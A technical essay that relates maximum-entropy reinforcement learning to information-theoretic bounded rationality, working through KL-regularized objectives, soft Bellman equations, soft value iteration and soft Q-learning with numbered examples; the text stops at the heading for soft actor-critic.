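# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning read as bounded rationality with an information cost

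## Sequential decisions, entropy and information cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns from rewards which actions to take. Ordinarily the agent looks for the behavior with the highest total reward, and there is always a best behavior that involves no randomness. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus to the reward at every step for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's choice is. The agent therefore keeps its choices partly random even when it knows which action brings the most reward.

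Economists and cognitive scientists reached nearly the same formula by modeling decision-makers who lack the resources to work out the best choice. In their version, the agent starts from a default behavior and is penalized for each bit by which it departs from that default. The entropy bonus is the special case in which the default gives every action equal probability.

### States, actions and values

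The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules giving the probability of each next state and the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, justify discounting by imagining that the process stops at a random time. A γ of 0.9 then means a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step.

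Two quantities summarize how good a policy π is. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under π. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

Q(s,a) = expected reward + γ × expected V(next state)

Suppose a delivery robot stands in a hall with a parcel. It can hand the parcel over at the desk for a reward of 1, which ends the job, or take the lift for no immediate reward. Upstairs, it chooses between a left door that gives a reward of 2 and a right door that gives 0, and either one ends the job. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a robot that always picks the left door, the lift has a Q-value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and beats the desk. If the robot tosses a coin between the doors, the upper floor has a value of only 1, the Q-value of the lift falls to 0.9, and the desk is the better choice. Later randomness can change which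 action is best now, so it matters whether an agent counts only its present randomness or its future randomness as well.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a policy in a given state is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

where the sum runs over the actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit; one nat is 1.44 bits. A fair coin toss between two doors has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit. A robot that picks the left door nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.325 nats (0.469 bits), and one that always picks it has an entropy of zero.

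Entropy takes one distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two, here a policy π and a second distribution ρ over the same actions:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) ln (π(a)/ρ(a))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For the 90/10 policy, the divergence from a 50/50 distribution is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats, or 0.531 bits. From an 80/20 distribution it is only 0.037 nats, and from a 20/80 distribution, which favors the wrong door, it is 1.146 nats. The policy is the same in all three cases, so the divergence depends heavily on the reference distribution.

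That starting point is the reference policy, ρ, the agent's default distribution over actions. Fox and colleagues call it the prior policy, and others call it the default policy. The information cost is the KL divergence from the reference policy to the policy the agent uses. The temperature α weights this cost, in units of reward per nat, though many authors use the inverse, β = 1/α. The agent maximizes the free energy, which is expected reward minus α times the information cost.

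The robot upstairs shows what the price does. Let the reference policy be a coin toss.

| Probability of left door | Expected reward | Information cost (nats) | Net at α = 1 | Net at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.082 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.368 | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.693 | 1.31 | −0.08 |

When the weight on information, α, is 1, the 90/10 policy beats certainty, because moving the last tenth of probability adds 0.2 to the expected reward but requires 0.325 more nats of information. At α = 3, the robot does better to stay close to the coin toss. The exact optimum gives the left door an 88 percent chance at α = 1 and 66 percent at α = 3. It is a Boltzmann policy, in which each action's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

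### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon proposed bounded rationality as an alternative to the assumption that decision-makers always find the best option, whatever the effort. Simon's decision-maker has limited time and computing power, and "satisfices", or settles for an option that is good enough.

Researchers have formalized this idea in several incompatible ways. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) list some of them: accept any policy within a fixed distance of the optimum, restrict the complexity of the program that computes the policy, model the decision procedure itself, or replace general principles with a collection of simple heuristics. The most obvious approach is to subtract a penalty for computation from the reward and maximize the difference. Ortega and colleagues object that this only gives the agent a new, typically harder optimization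 problem, whose computation must be penalized in turn, and so on without end.

The information-theoretic version begins with Ortega and Braun's *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012). Their example is an antelope choosing which way to flee. A predator would eat it before it had considered every path. They describe deciding as a change of probability distribution. The agent starts with a reference policy, and deliberation turns it into a better one at a cost. Ortega and Braun require that this cost depend only on probabilities, that it be the same whether the agent makes the change in one step or in several, and that reaching a less probable event cost more. Only a multiple of the negative logarithm of the probability meets all three requirements.

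The physical picture behind this is a gas molecule in a box. Confining the molecule to a fraction p of the box's volume fixes −log p units of information and takes work proportional to that amount. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions fixes the same amount of information in each case, but the work per unit of information differs between them. The temperature α corresponds to this ratio. As α falls toward zero, the agent becomes the perfect maximizer of classical theory, and as α grows without limit, the agent follows its reference policy.

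Ortega and colleagues later interpreted the information cost as search effort. An agent draws options at random from its reference distribution until it hits a target. If the target makes up one option in a hundred, the agent needs a hundred draws on average, and the information cost is the logarithm of that number, 4.6 nats. Each additional bit doubles the expected number of draws. They also simulated an agent with a million candidate policies that draws one at a time and accepts each with a probability that rises exponentially with its utility. Search effort grew roughly in proportion to β, while the gains in utility shrank. The total number of options made no difference as long as the proportion of good ones stayed the same.

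Thinking of the information cost as search effort makes it easier to understand, but the cost doesn't grow in proportion to the number of draws. Finding a one-in-a-thousand target takes ten times as many draws on average as finding a one-in-a-hundred target, yet its information cost is only 1.5 times as large (6.9 nats against 4.6). The information cost therefore understates the difference for an agent whose scarce resource is time.

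The theory avoids the endless regress because its agent does not reason about its own costs. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2018) describes an agent that tries to maximize ordinary utility but runs out of resources. To an outside observer, the interrupted attempt looks like a deliberate maximization of free energy. This seems a reasonable answer, though it means the theory only describes the agent as behaving as if it were weighing costs, and leaves open what goes on inside it.

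### Two lines of work

The two readings have separate histories. An early landmark on the entropy side is *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Williams and Peng, 1991). It used variants of REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a network's random outputs more probable when high reward follows them, to search for the maxima of several test functions. One variant also maximized entropy and performed especially well on the more hierarchically organized tasks.

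*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses entropy for a different purpose, to help infer the rewards a person was pursuing from that person's behavior. Many distributions over behaviors fit the same observations, so the method chooses the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preference that the data do not support. Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that assumed the fastest route. The randomness in this method represents the modeler's ignorance, and the argument for it does not involve limited resources.

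An example from the same paper shows the effect of counting entropy over a whole sequence. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One branches off at the start, and the other two share a road before they split. A driver who treats the two roads at the first junction as equally good takes the separate route half the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, so the driver takes the shared road two thirds of the time. The shared road has a higher value at the first junction because its value includes the entropy of the later choice.

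Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the method to environments with random transitions, where an agent cannot condition its actions on states it has not yet seen. The resulting recursion for V and Q is the same as value iteration, the textbook method for computing an optimal policy, except that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues later used this objective with deep neural networks, first in soft Q-learning and then in soft actor-critic, which learns a policy network alongside its value estimates.

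The information-cost approach started in control theory. Ortega and Lee trace it to work by Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2006 on control problems that become linear, and so much easier to solve, under a suitable measure of control cost. Todorov's agent incurs a penalty, measured as a KL divergence, for pushing a system away from what it would do if left alone. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) then derived a cost of the same form from axioms about decision-making, without reference to any particular machine. Ortega and Braun (2013) presented the developed theory in a physics journal.

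Fox and colleagues added the information cost to trial-and-error learning. Their algorithm, G-learning, penalizes the agent for departing from a simple reference policy and reduces the penalty as the agent gains experience. The optimal policy weights each action's reference probability by an exponential of the action's value. If the reference is uniform, giving every action the same probability, the reference probabilities cancel and the policy has the same form as Ziebart's. By then, two communities were using the same equation but justifying it differently.

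### Two quantities called free energy

The term "free energy" here is easily confused with Karl Friston's free energy principle, which Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, describes as a general theory of systems that maintain a separation from their environment and can be seen as performing approximate Bayesian inference. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, separate the two ideas. The free energy of bounded rationality comes from a constraint: an agent wants utility but can use only limited information, and α (or β) is the exchange rate between the two that this limit implies. Friston's variational free energy measures how badly a trial distribution fits a given function that need not sum to one, and minimizing it is a way to carry out Bayesian inference without computing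 the normalizing sum directly. Either formula can be converted into the other by a change of notation, but the variational version assumes neither a limit on information nor a trade-off, so an argument for Friston's principle is not an argument for an information cost. Below, free energy means expected reward minus α times the information cost, which the agent maximizes. Physicists, for whom energy corresponds to negative reward, minimize the same expression with its sign reversed.

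### What the equation is supposed to deliver

Practitioners usually adopt an entropy term because they expect it to help, and rarely because they believe their agent is short of information. They expect three kinds of benefit, and the most familiar is exploration. An agent that gives every action some probability keeps trying different actions and may find better ones. Gottwald and Braun mention this as a standard use of entropy terms in modern algorithms.

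Ortega and Lee proved that maximizing free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who can subtract from the agent's payoffs but incurs an exponentially rising penalty for doing so. A random policy is then a form of robustness, because it protects the agent against this adversary. The equivalence does not establish how closely the adversary resembles the disturbances a real robot faces.

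Another claim is that the regularized problem is easier to optimize, and Fox and colleagues give one reason. An agent's value estimates are noisy early in learning, so the highest of several estimates tends to be too high, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated most. A softer choice reduces this bias, so the agent has to undo fewer early mistakes later.

These benefits and the bounded-rationality interpretation need separate tests, because either could hold without the other. For the interpretation, the question is whether the information cost measures something the agent is short of. Gottwald and Braun concede that a cost of this kind depends only on the distributions before and after deliberation, not on the process in between. It can stand in for one resource, such as processing time, but it does not determine how to weigh time, memory and power against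 one another when all of them matter.

The difficulty is sharper with a uniform reference, which Fox and colleagues use in their experiments to represent an agent with no prior knowledge of which actions are good. Such ignorance doesn't imply that acting randomly uses few resources. A robot arm that holds still puts nearly all of its probability on one action, so its information cost against a uniform reference is among the highest possible, while moving at random has no information cost. Anyone who interprets the entropy bonus as a cost has to say which of the arm's resources it reflects.

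## Writing an entropy bonus as an information cost

An entropy bonus can replace an information cost only if both lead the agent to the same behavior. They do when the reference policy is uniform and a certain constant is the same in every state. A single decision shows where the constant comes from.

### The best policy for one decision

Suppose an agent has a finite set of actions, with expected rewards Q(a) and reference probabilities ρ(a). It looks for the policy π with the highest free energy:

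F(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) − α KL(π‖ρ)

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, solve this by guessing the answer and then measuring how far every other policy is from it. Their guess is the Boltzmann policy:

π\*(a) = ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/α)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives ln π\*(a) = ln ρ(a) + Q(a)/α − ln Z, and putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

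KL(π‖π\*) = KL(π‖ρ) − (1/α) Σ π(a) Q(a) + ln Z

Multiplying by α and rearranging gives

F(π) = α ln Z − α KL(π‖π\*)

On the right-hand side, only the divergence depends on π, and it vanishes only when π equals π\*, so the Boltzmann policy is the only optimum. Its free energy is the soft value:

V = α ln Σ ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/α)

The identity also shows that any other policy loses exactly α times its divergence from the optimal policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states the same result for post-training, the adjustment of a model after its initial training, with a reference that need not be uniform. Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A short variational proof of equivalence*, note that probability theorists call the identity the Donsker–Varadhan formula and that it also holds for continuous actions.

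### An example with three actions

Let the three actions have rewards Q = (1, 0.5, 0), with a uniform reference policy and α = 0.5. The values of exp(Q/α) are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. The reference probabilities of one third cancel, so dividing each value by the sum gives the policy (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Each action is 2.72 times as likely as the next because their rewards differ by 0.5, which equals the temperature α.

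The expected reward is 0.7876 and the information cost is 0.2662 nats. The free energy is therefore 0.7876 − 0.5 × 0.2662 = 0.6545, and the soft-value formula gives the same number, 0.5 × ln(11.107/3). Richemond and Maginnis leave out the α in front of the logarithm in two of their equations. Without it, the value would be 1.309, which is more than the largest available reward.

Always taking the best action earns a reward of 1 but requires ln 3 = 1.0986 nats of information. At an information cost of 0.5 per nat, this leaves 0.4507. Choosing at random earns 0.5 and requires no information, so an agent limited to these two policies should choose at random.

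The temperature moves the agent between two extremes:

| α | Policy | Expected reward | Information cost (nats) | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 0.997 | 1.058 | 0.891 |
| 0.5 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.788 | 0.266 | 0.654 |
| 2 | 0.419, 0.326, 0.254 | 0.582 | 0.021 | 0.541 |
| 10 | 0.350, 0.333, 0.317 | 0.517 | 0.001 | 0.508 |

The formula for the soft value shows why the agent becomes a perfect maximizer as α approaches zero. Z is at least ρ(a\*) exp(Q(a\*)/α), the contribution of the best action a\*, and at most exp(Q(a\*)/α). The soft value therefore lies between Q(a\*) + α ln ρ(a\*) and Q(a\*), and the gap closes as α shrinks. This requires the reference policy to give the best action some probability, because the agent can't take an action that the reference rules out, however small α is. If several actions tie for best and the reference is uniform,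 the limiting policy divides its probability equally among them, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

As α grows without limit, exp(Q/α) approaches 1 + Q/α, and the soft value approaches Σ ρ(a) Q(a). This sum is the expected value of following the reference, which is 0.5 here.

### A cap on information instead of a price

For an agent with limited capacity, a fixed budget may seem more natural than a price. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, start from such a budget. Their agent maximizes expected reward subject to KL(π‖ρ) ≤ K, and they turn the cap into a price by means of a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for constrained optimization. (They write α for the inverse temperature, β above.)

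If the Boltzmann policy at temperature α has information cost K, no policy with a cost of at most K has a higher reward. The Boltzmann policy maximizes free energy, which is reward minus α times information cost. So if another policy has cost k ≤ K, its reward minus αk is at most the Boltzmann policy's reward minus αK. Its reward is therefore lower by at least α(K − k), which is never negative.

As α rises from zero, the information cost of the Boltzmann policy falls steadily to zero, so every cap that limits the agent has a matching value of α. In the example, a cap of 0.2662 nats corresponds to α = 0.5. This multiplier is also the rate at which expected reward grows with the cap, so raising the cap by 0.01 nats would add about 0.005. A cap of ln 3 nats or more doesn't limit the agent, which can always choose the best action, so the multiplier is zero.

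A fixed cap on information and a fixed α match for only one set of rewards at a time. If all rewards double, an agent with a fixed cap behaves as before, and its implied α doubles. An agent with α fixed at 0.5 instead takes the best of the three actions 87 percent of the time, up from 67 percent. Anyone who interprets α as a limit on the agent's capacity has to decide which of these agents they mean.

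With many states, a single α corresponds to a cap on the average information cost across them. Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2019) state their constraint this way in *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems*. Applying the same cap to each state separately would generally require a different α for each state.

### The constant between the two forms

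A uniform reference gives each of |A| actions a probability of 1/|A|. The information cost is then

KL(π‖uniform) = Σ π(a) ln(|A| π(a)) = ln|A| − H(π)

Entropy is therefore ln|A| minus the information cost, and

Σ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π) = F(π) + α ln|A|

The left-hand side is the entropy form of the objective, and F(π) is the KL form. They differ by α ln|A|, which doesn't depend on the policy, so the same policy maximizes both. In the example, the entropy is 0.8324 nats and the entropy form is 0.7876 + 0.5 × 0.8324 = 1.2038. This exceeds the free energy by 0.5 × ln 3 = 0.5493.

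Researchers in both reinforcement learning and bounded rationality accept this translation. Schulman and colleagues use the KL form because it is more general, and recover the usual entropy bonus "up to a constant" by making the reference uniform. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the name "maximum entropy" only for the uniform case. Hihn and colleagues, who work on bounded rationality, describe maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as penalizing deviation from a fixed uniform prior.

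### Many steps

Over a sequence of decisions, the agent maximizes the expected sum of γ^t (r_t − α KL_t), where r_t is the reward at step t and KL_t is the information cost of the policy in the state it has reached. Schulman and colleagues define Q(s,a) so that it leaves out the information cost of the present step, because the action a is already settled, but includes all later costs. The present decision is then the one-step problem again, with future rewards and future information costs both folded into Q:

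Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α ln Σ ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over possible next states. Together these two lines are the soft Bellman equation, in which the logarithm replaces the usual maximum.

The delivery robot illustrates the recursion. Let α = 1 and let the reference be a coin toss in both states. Upstairs, the doors are worth 2 and 0, so the soft value is ln((e² + 1)/2) = 1.434. The lift has a Q-value of 0.9 × 1.434 = 1.290, compared with 1 for the desk, so the robot takes the lift 57 percent of the time. If the robot ignored the information cost of the later choice and counted only the reward it would collect there, it would value the lift at 1.585 and take it 64 percent of the time. Richemond and Maginnis regard carrying the regularization through the Bellman equation, instead of applying it to each decision alone, as the key development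 in the work they survey.

The equation defines V in terms of itself, so we need to prove that a solution exists. Let T be the operation that takes a guess V, computes Q from it and returns the soft value of every state. Let V₁ and V₂ be two guesses that differ by at most δ in any state. Their Q-values differ by at most γδ, because Q contains the next state's value multiplied by γ. Adding γδ to every Q-value multiplies each exponential by exp(γδ/α), which raises the soft value by exactly γδ. Since the soft value never falls when a Q-value rises, TV₁ is at most TV₂ + γδ in every state. Swapping the guesses gives the opposite bound, so TV₁ and TV₂ differ by at most γδ.

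An operation that shrinks all differences between guesses by a fixed factor below one is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating it leads from any starting guess to a single solution. Richemond and Maginnis instead appeal to Brouwer's theorem and suggest that it would be enough for differences not to grow, but this condition does not guarantee a solution. With one state, one action, a reward of 1 and no discounting, the operation adds 1 to V every time, so differences never grow but no solution exists.

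Grau-Moya and colleagues use the contraction to bound the number of rounds needed. If all values start at zero, the error after i rounds is at most γ^i η/(1 − γ), where η is the largest absolute reward. If η is at most 1 and γ = 0.9, 66 rounds bring every value within 0.01 of the solution.

The proof needs a discount factor below one. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) considers a problem with a safe action (reward 10, discount factor 0.5) and a risky one (reward −25, discount factor 2, as for a compounding investment). A perfect maximizer always plays safe and gets a value of 20. A Boltzmann policy gives the risky action some probability at any temperature, and the entropy form of the value equation has no finite solution once α exceeds about 2.6.

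### Choice and chance

The soft Bellman equation takes the logarithm of a sum over the agent's actions but an ordinary average over next states. The probability of a sequence of states and actions is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The environment's factors are the same under π and ρ, so they cancel in the ratio of the two sequence probabilities, and only the agent's choices contribute to the information cost.

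If the lift dropped the robot at a random door, the upper floor would be worth 1, the plain average of 2 and 0. When the robot can choose its door, the floor is worth 1.434. Applying the soft formula to the lift's randomness as well would treat the robot as having some control over where the lift stops. Grau-Moya and colleagues extend the formula to the environment through a separate term with its own coefficient. This term lets the agent's beliefs about uncertain transitions shift toward the best case or the worst.

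Pitis uses the distinction between choice and chance to reconcile the bonus with expected utility theory, whose independence axiom requires a lottery to be worth the weighted average of its outcomes. An entropy bonus breaks this rule wherever the agent chooses. Pitis applies the axiom only to chance, and assumes for choice that better actions are more likely and that the relative probability of two actions doesn't depend on which others are available. Each of these two conditions on choice has a counterpart for state values. With at least three actions, these assumptions yield the Boltzmann policy, the entropy bonus and the soft Bellman equation.

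In this reading, the entropy bonus rewards the agent for being able to choose, and no limited resource is involved. Pitis acknowledges that the axioms assume choice is valuable without explaining why. The derivation therefore offers a competing interpretation of the same equation, and neither interpretation follows from the mathematics alone.

### When the constant matters

If every state has |A| actions and the process never ends, the value of every state is α ln|A|/(1 − γ) higher in the entropy form than in the KL form, but the agent's decisions are the same. An agent that faces the three-action problem forever, with γ = 0.9, has a value of 6.545 in the KL form and 12.038 in the entropy form. The agent can collect a total reward of at most 10, so the entropy-form value is a poor forecast of reward.

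Episodes that can end are one exception, because the agent receives the constant only until the episode ends. Handing over the parcel at the desk ends the robot's job, so switching from the KL form to the entropy form raises its probability of taking the lift from 57 to 71 percent.

The two forms also differ when states have different numbers of actions. Suppose no action brings any reward and α = 0.5. In the KL form with a uniform reference, a state with two actions and a state with a hundred are both worth zero. In the entropy form they are worth 0.347 and 2.303 for a single decision, so the agent would give up nearly two units of reward to reach the state with a hundred actions. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023) also notes that pure entropy regularization drives an agent, other things equal, toward states where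 it can act as randomly as possible, while a KL penalty keeps it near a default policy.

*Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes correcting the entropy term in training by dividing the entropy in each state by its maximum, ln|A(s)|. Tests of whether this helped were inconclusive. The KL form instead subtracts the maximum. Dividing also lowers the effective temperature in states with many actions, which changes the policy there.

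A bad option can lower a state's value in the KL form but not in the entropy form. Removing the worthless third action from the example lowers the entropy form's value from 1.204 to 1.157, but raises the KL form's free energy from 0.654 to 0.810, with the reference now uniform over two actions. Pitis requires that an extra option never lower the value of a state, and the entropy form satisfies this. The value in the KL form with a uniform reference, known as mellowmax, fails Pitis's condition linking an action's probability to the value lost by removing it. But if an agent has to search among its options, one would expect a useless action to lower the value, because it makes the good ones harder to find. A reader who treats the bonus as a search cost should therefore prefer the KL form whenever the number of available actions varies.

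With continuous actions, the sum in the entropy becomes an integral over a probability density, and because a density can exceed one, the entropy can be negative. A steering command spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1 has an entropy of ln 0.1 = −2.303 nats. If commands range from −1 to 1, the uniform reference has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, and the information cost is 0.693 + 2.303 = 2.996 nats. The identity still holds, with the logarithm of the range's width in place of ln|A|, and the information cost remains positive. But the entropy bonus for such a precise command is negative, so in episodes that can end, it may lead the agent to stop sooner.

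If the range of actions is unbounded, no uniform probability distribution exists, so the entropy form has no exact KL counterpart. Pitis observes that continuous problems require a choice of which measure counts as uniform, and that soft actor-critic uses ordinary length or volume in the action coordinates its designers chose.

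## Solving the problem: soft value iteration, soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

The contraction proof also gives an algorithm, soft value iteration, for an agent that knows the rewards and transition probabilities. The agent applies the soft Bellman equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. If all values start at zero, the values after k sweeps are the highest free energies the agent can collect in k decisions. An agent that doesn't know the rewards and transition probabilities has to estimate the values from experience, and its estimates differ from the exact free energy in several ways.

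### Soft value iteration by hand

A cleaning robot is either at its dock or on the floor, and in each place it can stay or move to the other. Staying at the dock gives a reward of 1, staying on the floor gives 3, and moving gives 0. Let γ = 0.5 and α = 1, and let the reference policy choose each action with probability 0.5.

In the first sweep, all next-state values are zero, so the Q-values equal the rewards. The soft value is ln((e¹ + e⁰)/2) = 0.620 at the dock and ln((e³ + e⁰)/2) = 2.355 on the floor. In the second sweep, the Q-values at the dock are 1 + 0.5 × 0.620 = 1.310 for staying and 0.5 × 2.355 = 1.178 for moving, which gives the dock a soft value of 1.246.

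| Sweep | Q(dock, stay) | Q(dock, move) | V(dock) | V(floor) | Probability of leaving the dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.620 | 2.355 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.310 | 1.178 | 1.246 | 3.505 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.623 | 1.753 | 1.690 | 4.075 | 0.53 |
| Limit | 2.111 | 2.322 | 2.222 | 4.643 | 0.55 |

With one or two decisions left, the robot prefers to stay at the dock. With three or more, it leans toward leaving because it has time to benefit from the floor. A perfect maximizer would always leave, since leaving is worth 3 and staying only 2.5. For the regularized robot, the gap is 0.211 instead of 0.5. It has to override the coin toss at every step to remain on the floor, using about 0.62 nats of information each time, and this lowers the floor's value from 6 to 4.643.

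### Soft policy iteration

Soft policy iteration works on an explicit policy and alternates between two steps. Soft evaluation finds the free energy of the current policy π by repeating

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − α ln(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s))]

The second line is an ordinary average under π, so the result is the free energy of π, which may be far below the optimal policy's soft value. The improvement step then replaces π with a policy proportional to ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α), the Boltzmann policy for the Q-function just computed.

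Suppose the cleaning robot starts with the reference policy, which has no information cost and a free energy of 1.5 at the dock and 2.5 on the floor. The improved policy leaves the dock 38 percent of the time and stays on the floor 97 percent of the time, and its free energies are 2.128 and 4.629. A second round brings both values within 0.001 of the limits in the table. Policy iteration needs fewer rounds than value iteration needs sweeps, but each round includes a complete evaluation of the current policy.

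Improvement never lowers the free energy of any state. To prove this, let π be the old policy and π′ the Boltzmann policy for Q^π, the old policy's soft Q-function. The identity for a single decision, F(π) = α ln Z − α KL(π‖π′), holds in every state if Q^π takes the place of the rewards. An agent that uses π′ for one decision and π afterwards therefore has a value of

V^π(s) + α KL(π(·|s)‖π′(·|s))

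which is never less than V^π(s). The same holds in whatever state comes next, so using π′ for a second decision cannot lower the value either, and so on for a third and a fourth. After n decisions, the old policy affects only a remainder multiplied by γ^n, which vanishes as n grows. The free energy of π′ is thus at least that of π everywhere. The gains stop only when the divergence is zero in every state. At that point π is the Boltzmann policy for its own Q-function, so its values satisfy the soft Bellman equation and it is the regularized optimum.

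Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, prove that when an agent can represent only some policies, such as Gaussian ones, soft policy iteration converges to the best policy it can represent. Each improvement step picks the representable policy with the smallest divergence from the Boltzmann policy. The old policy is still a candidate, so the new one is at least as good. The proof assumes a finite number of actions, which keeps the entropy bounded. It also assumes that the agent can choose its policy in each state separately, whereas in a neural network a change that helps in one state may hurt in another.

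### Soft Q-learning and G-learning

An agent without a model sees only transitions: it was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in s′. Tabular soft Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values and moves one entry a small way toward a target after each transition:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − κ) Q(s,a) + κ [r + γ α ln Σ ρ(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′,a′)/α)]

Here κ is the learning rate. The target is a one-sample estimate of the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation, and so of the best free energy available after taking a in s. One sample is enough because the equation takes an ordinary average over next states. If that average were inside the logarithm, a one-sample target would be biased.

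Suppose the robot leaves the dock and its current estimates for the floor are 4 for staying and 1 for moving. The soft value of the floor is 3.355, so the target is 1.678. With κ = 0.1, the update lowers an old estimate of 2 for leaving the dock to 1.968. Ordinary Q-learning would use the larger of the two floor estimates and get a target of 2. An agent that assumed it would follow the reference from then on would average the two estimates and get a target of 1.25.

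G-learning, the algorithm of Fox and colleagues, is the same update with costs in place of rewards and an explicit reference policy. Their function G corresponds to −Q and their β to 1/α:

G(s,a) ← (1 − κ) G(s,a) + κ [c − (γ/β) ln Σ ρ(a′|s′) exp(−β G(s′,a′))]

G is the expected cost plus the information cost of all later steps. Fox and colleagues prove that for a fixed β the table of G values converges with probability 1 to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The agent can gather experience with any policy that meets the first condition, because the update uses only the reference policy and the table.

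An explicit reference policy lets the agent use knowledge that is only usually right. In ordinary Q-learning, a designer who knows that walking into walls is useless can delete those actions. If such moves are usually but not always harmful, G-learning can give them a low reference probability. For the robot, a reference policy that stays on the floor nine times in ten raises the target for leaving the dock from 1.678 to 1.950, because staying on the floor now requires little information.

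In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) points out that assuming a uniform reference loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any other reference. Since −α KL(π‖ρ) equals α H(π) plus the average of α ln ρ(a|s), an entropy-bonus algorithm given the reward r + α ln ρ(a|s) solves the KL problem for ρ. This is convenient in programming but awkward for the bounded-rationality reading, because at any one temperature an agent whose default favors an action behaves exactly like one that receives extra reward for it.

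Fox and colleagues raise β in proportion to the number of updates, so the weight on the information cost falls toward zero and G-learning turns into ordinary Q-learning. Their agent starts with little data but has no lasting limit on its capacity.

Schulman and colleagues tested soft targets on Atari games by changing one line in a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. All versions explored in the same way. With a temperature of 0.1, the entropy form did slightly better than the standard algorithm, but the KL form did worse. The entropy and KL forms differ only by the constant α ln|A|, so the gain may have come from the entropy form's incentive to keep the game going rather than from soft values. With only two runs per game, the comparison is suggestive at best.

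### Continuous actions

A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so the agent can't sum over them to find the soft value, and it can't easily draw an action from the Boltzmann policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) offers a solution to each problem.

Soft Q-learning estimates the soft value by importance sampling. The agent draws several actions from a distribution q, divides exp(Q/α) by each action's density under q, averages the results and multiplies the logarithm of that average by α. A uniform q is the simplest choice but works poorly when actions have many dimensions.

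The logarithm of an average over a few draws underestimates the soft value on average. In the example with floor estimates of 4 and 1, one uniform draw (with the constant for the KL form) gives 2.5 on average, which is the value of following the reference policy. Two draws give 2.93, and the true soft value is 3.355. An agent with few samples behaves as if it were more limited than its temperature implies. The error disappears if q is exactly the Boltzmann policy, since the ratio is then the same for every action. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore prefer to draw from the current policy, although it only approximates the Boltzmann policy.

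That approximation is a second network, which turns random noise into actions. During training, each sampled action moves toward higher Q-values while a repulsive term pushes the samples apart, which approximately minimizes the KL divergence between the network's action distribution and the Boltzmann policy. Without the repulsion, the network would only look for the best action, as in deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns a policy with no randomness. In a test where a point moved on a plane toward any of four equally good goals, the learned policy reached all four, whereas a DDPG policy committed to one at random.

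### Soft actor-critic

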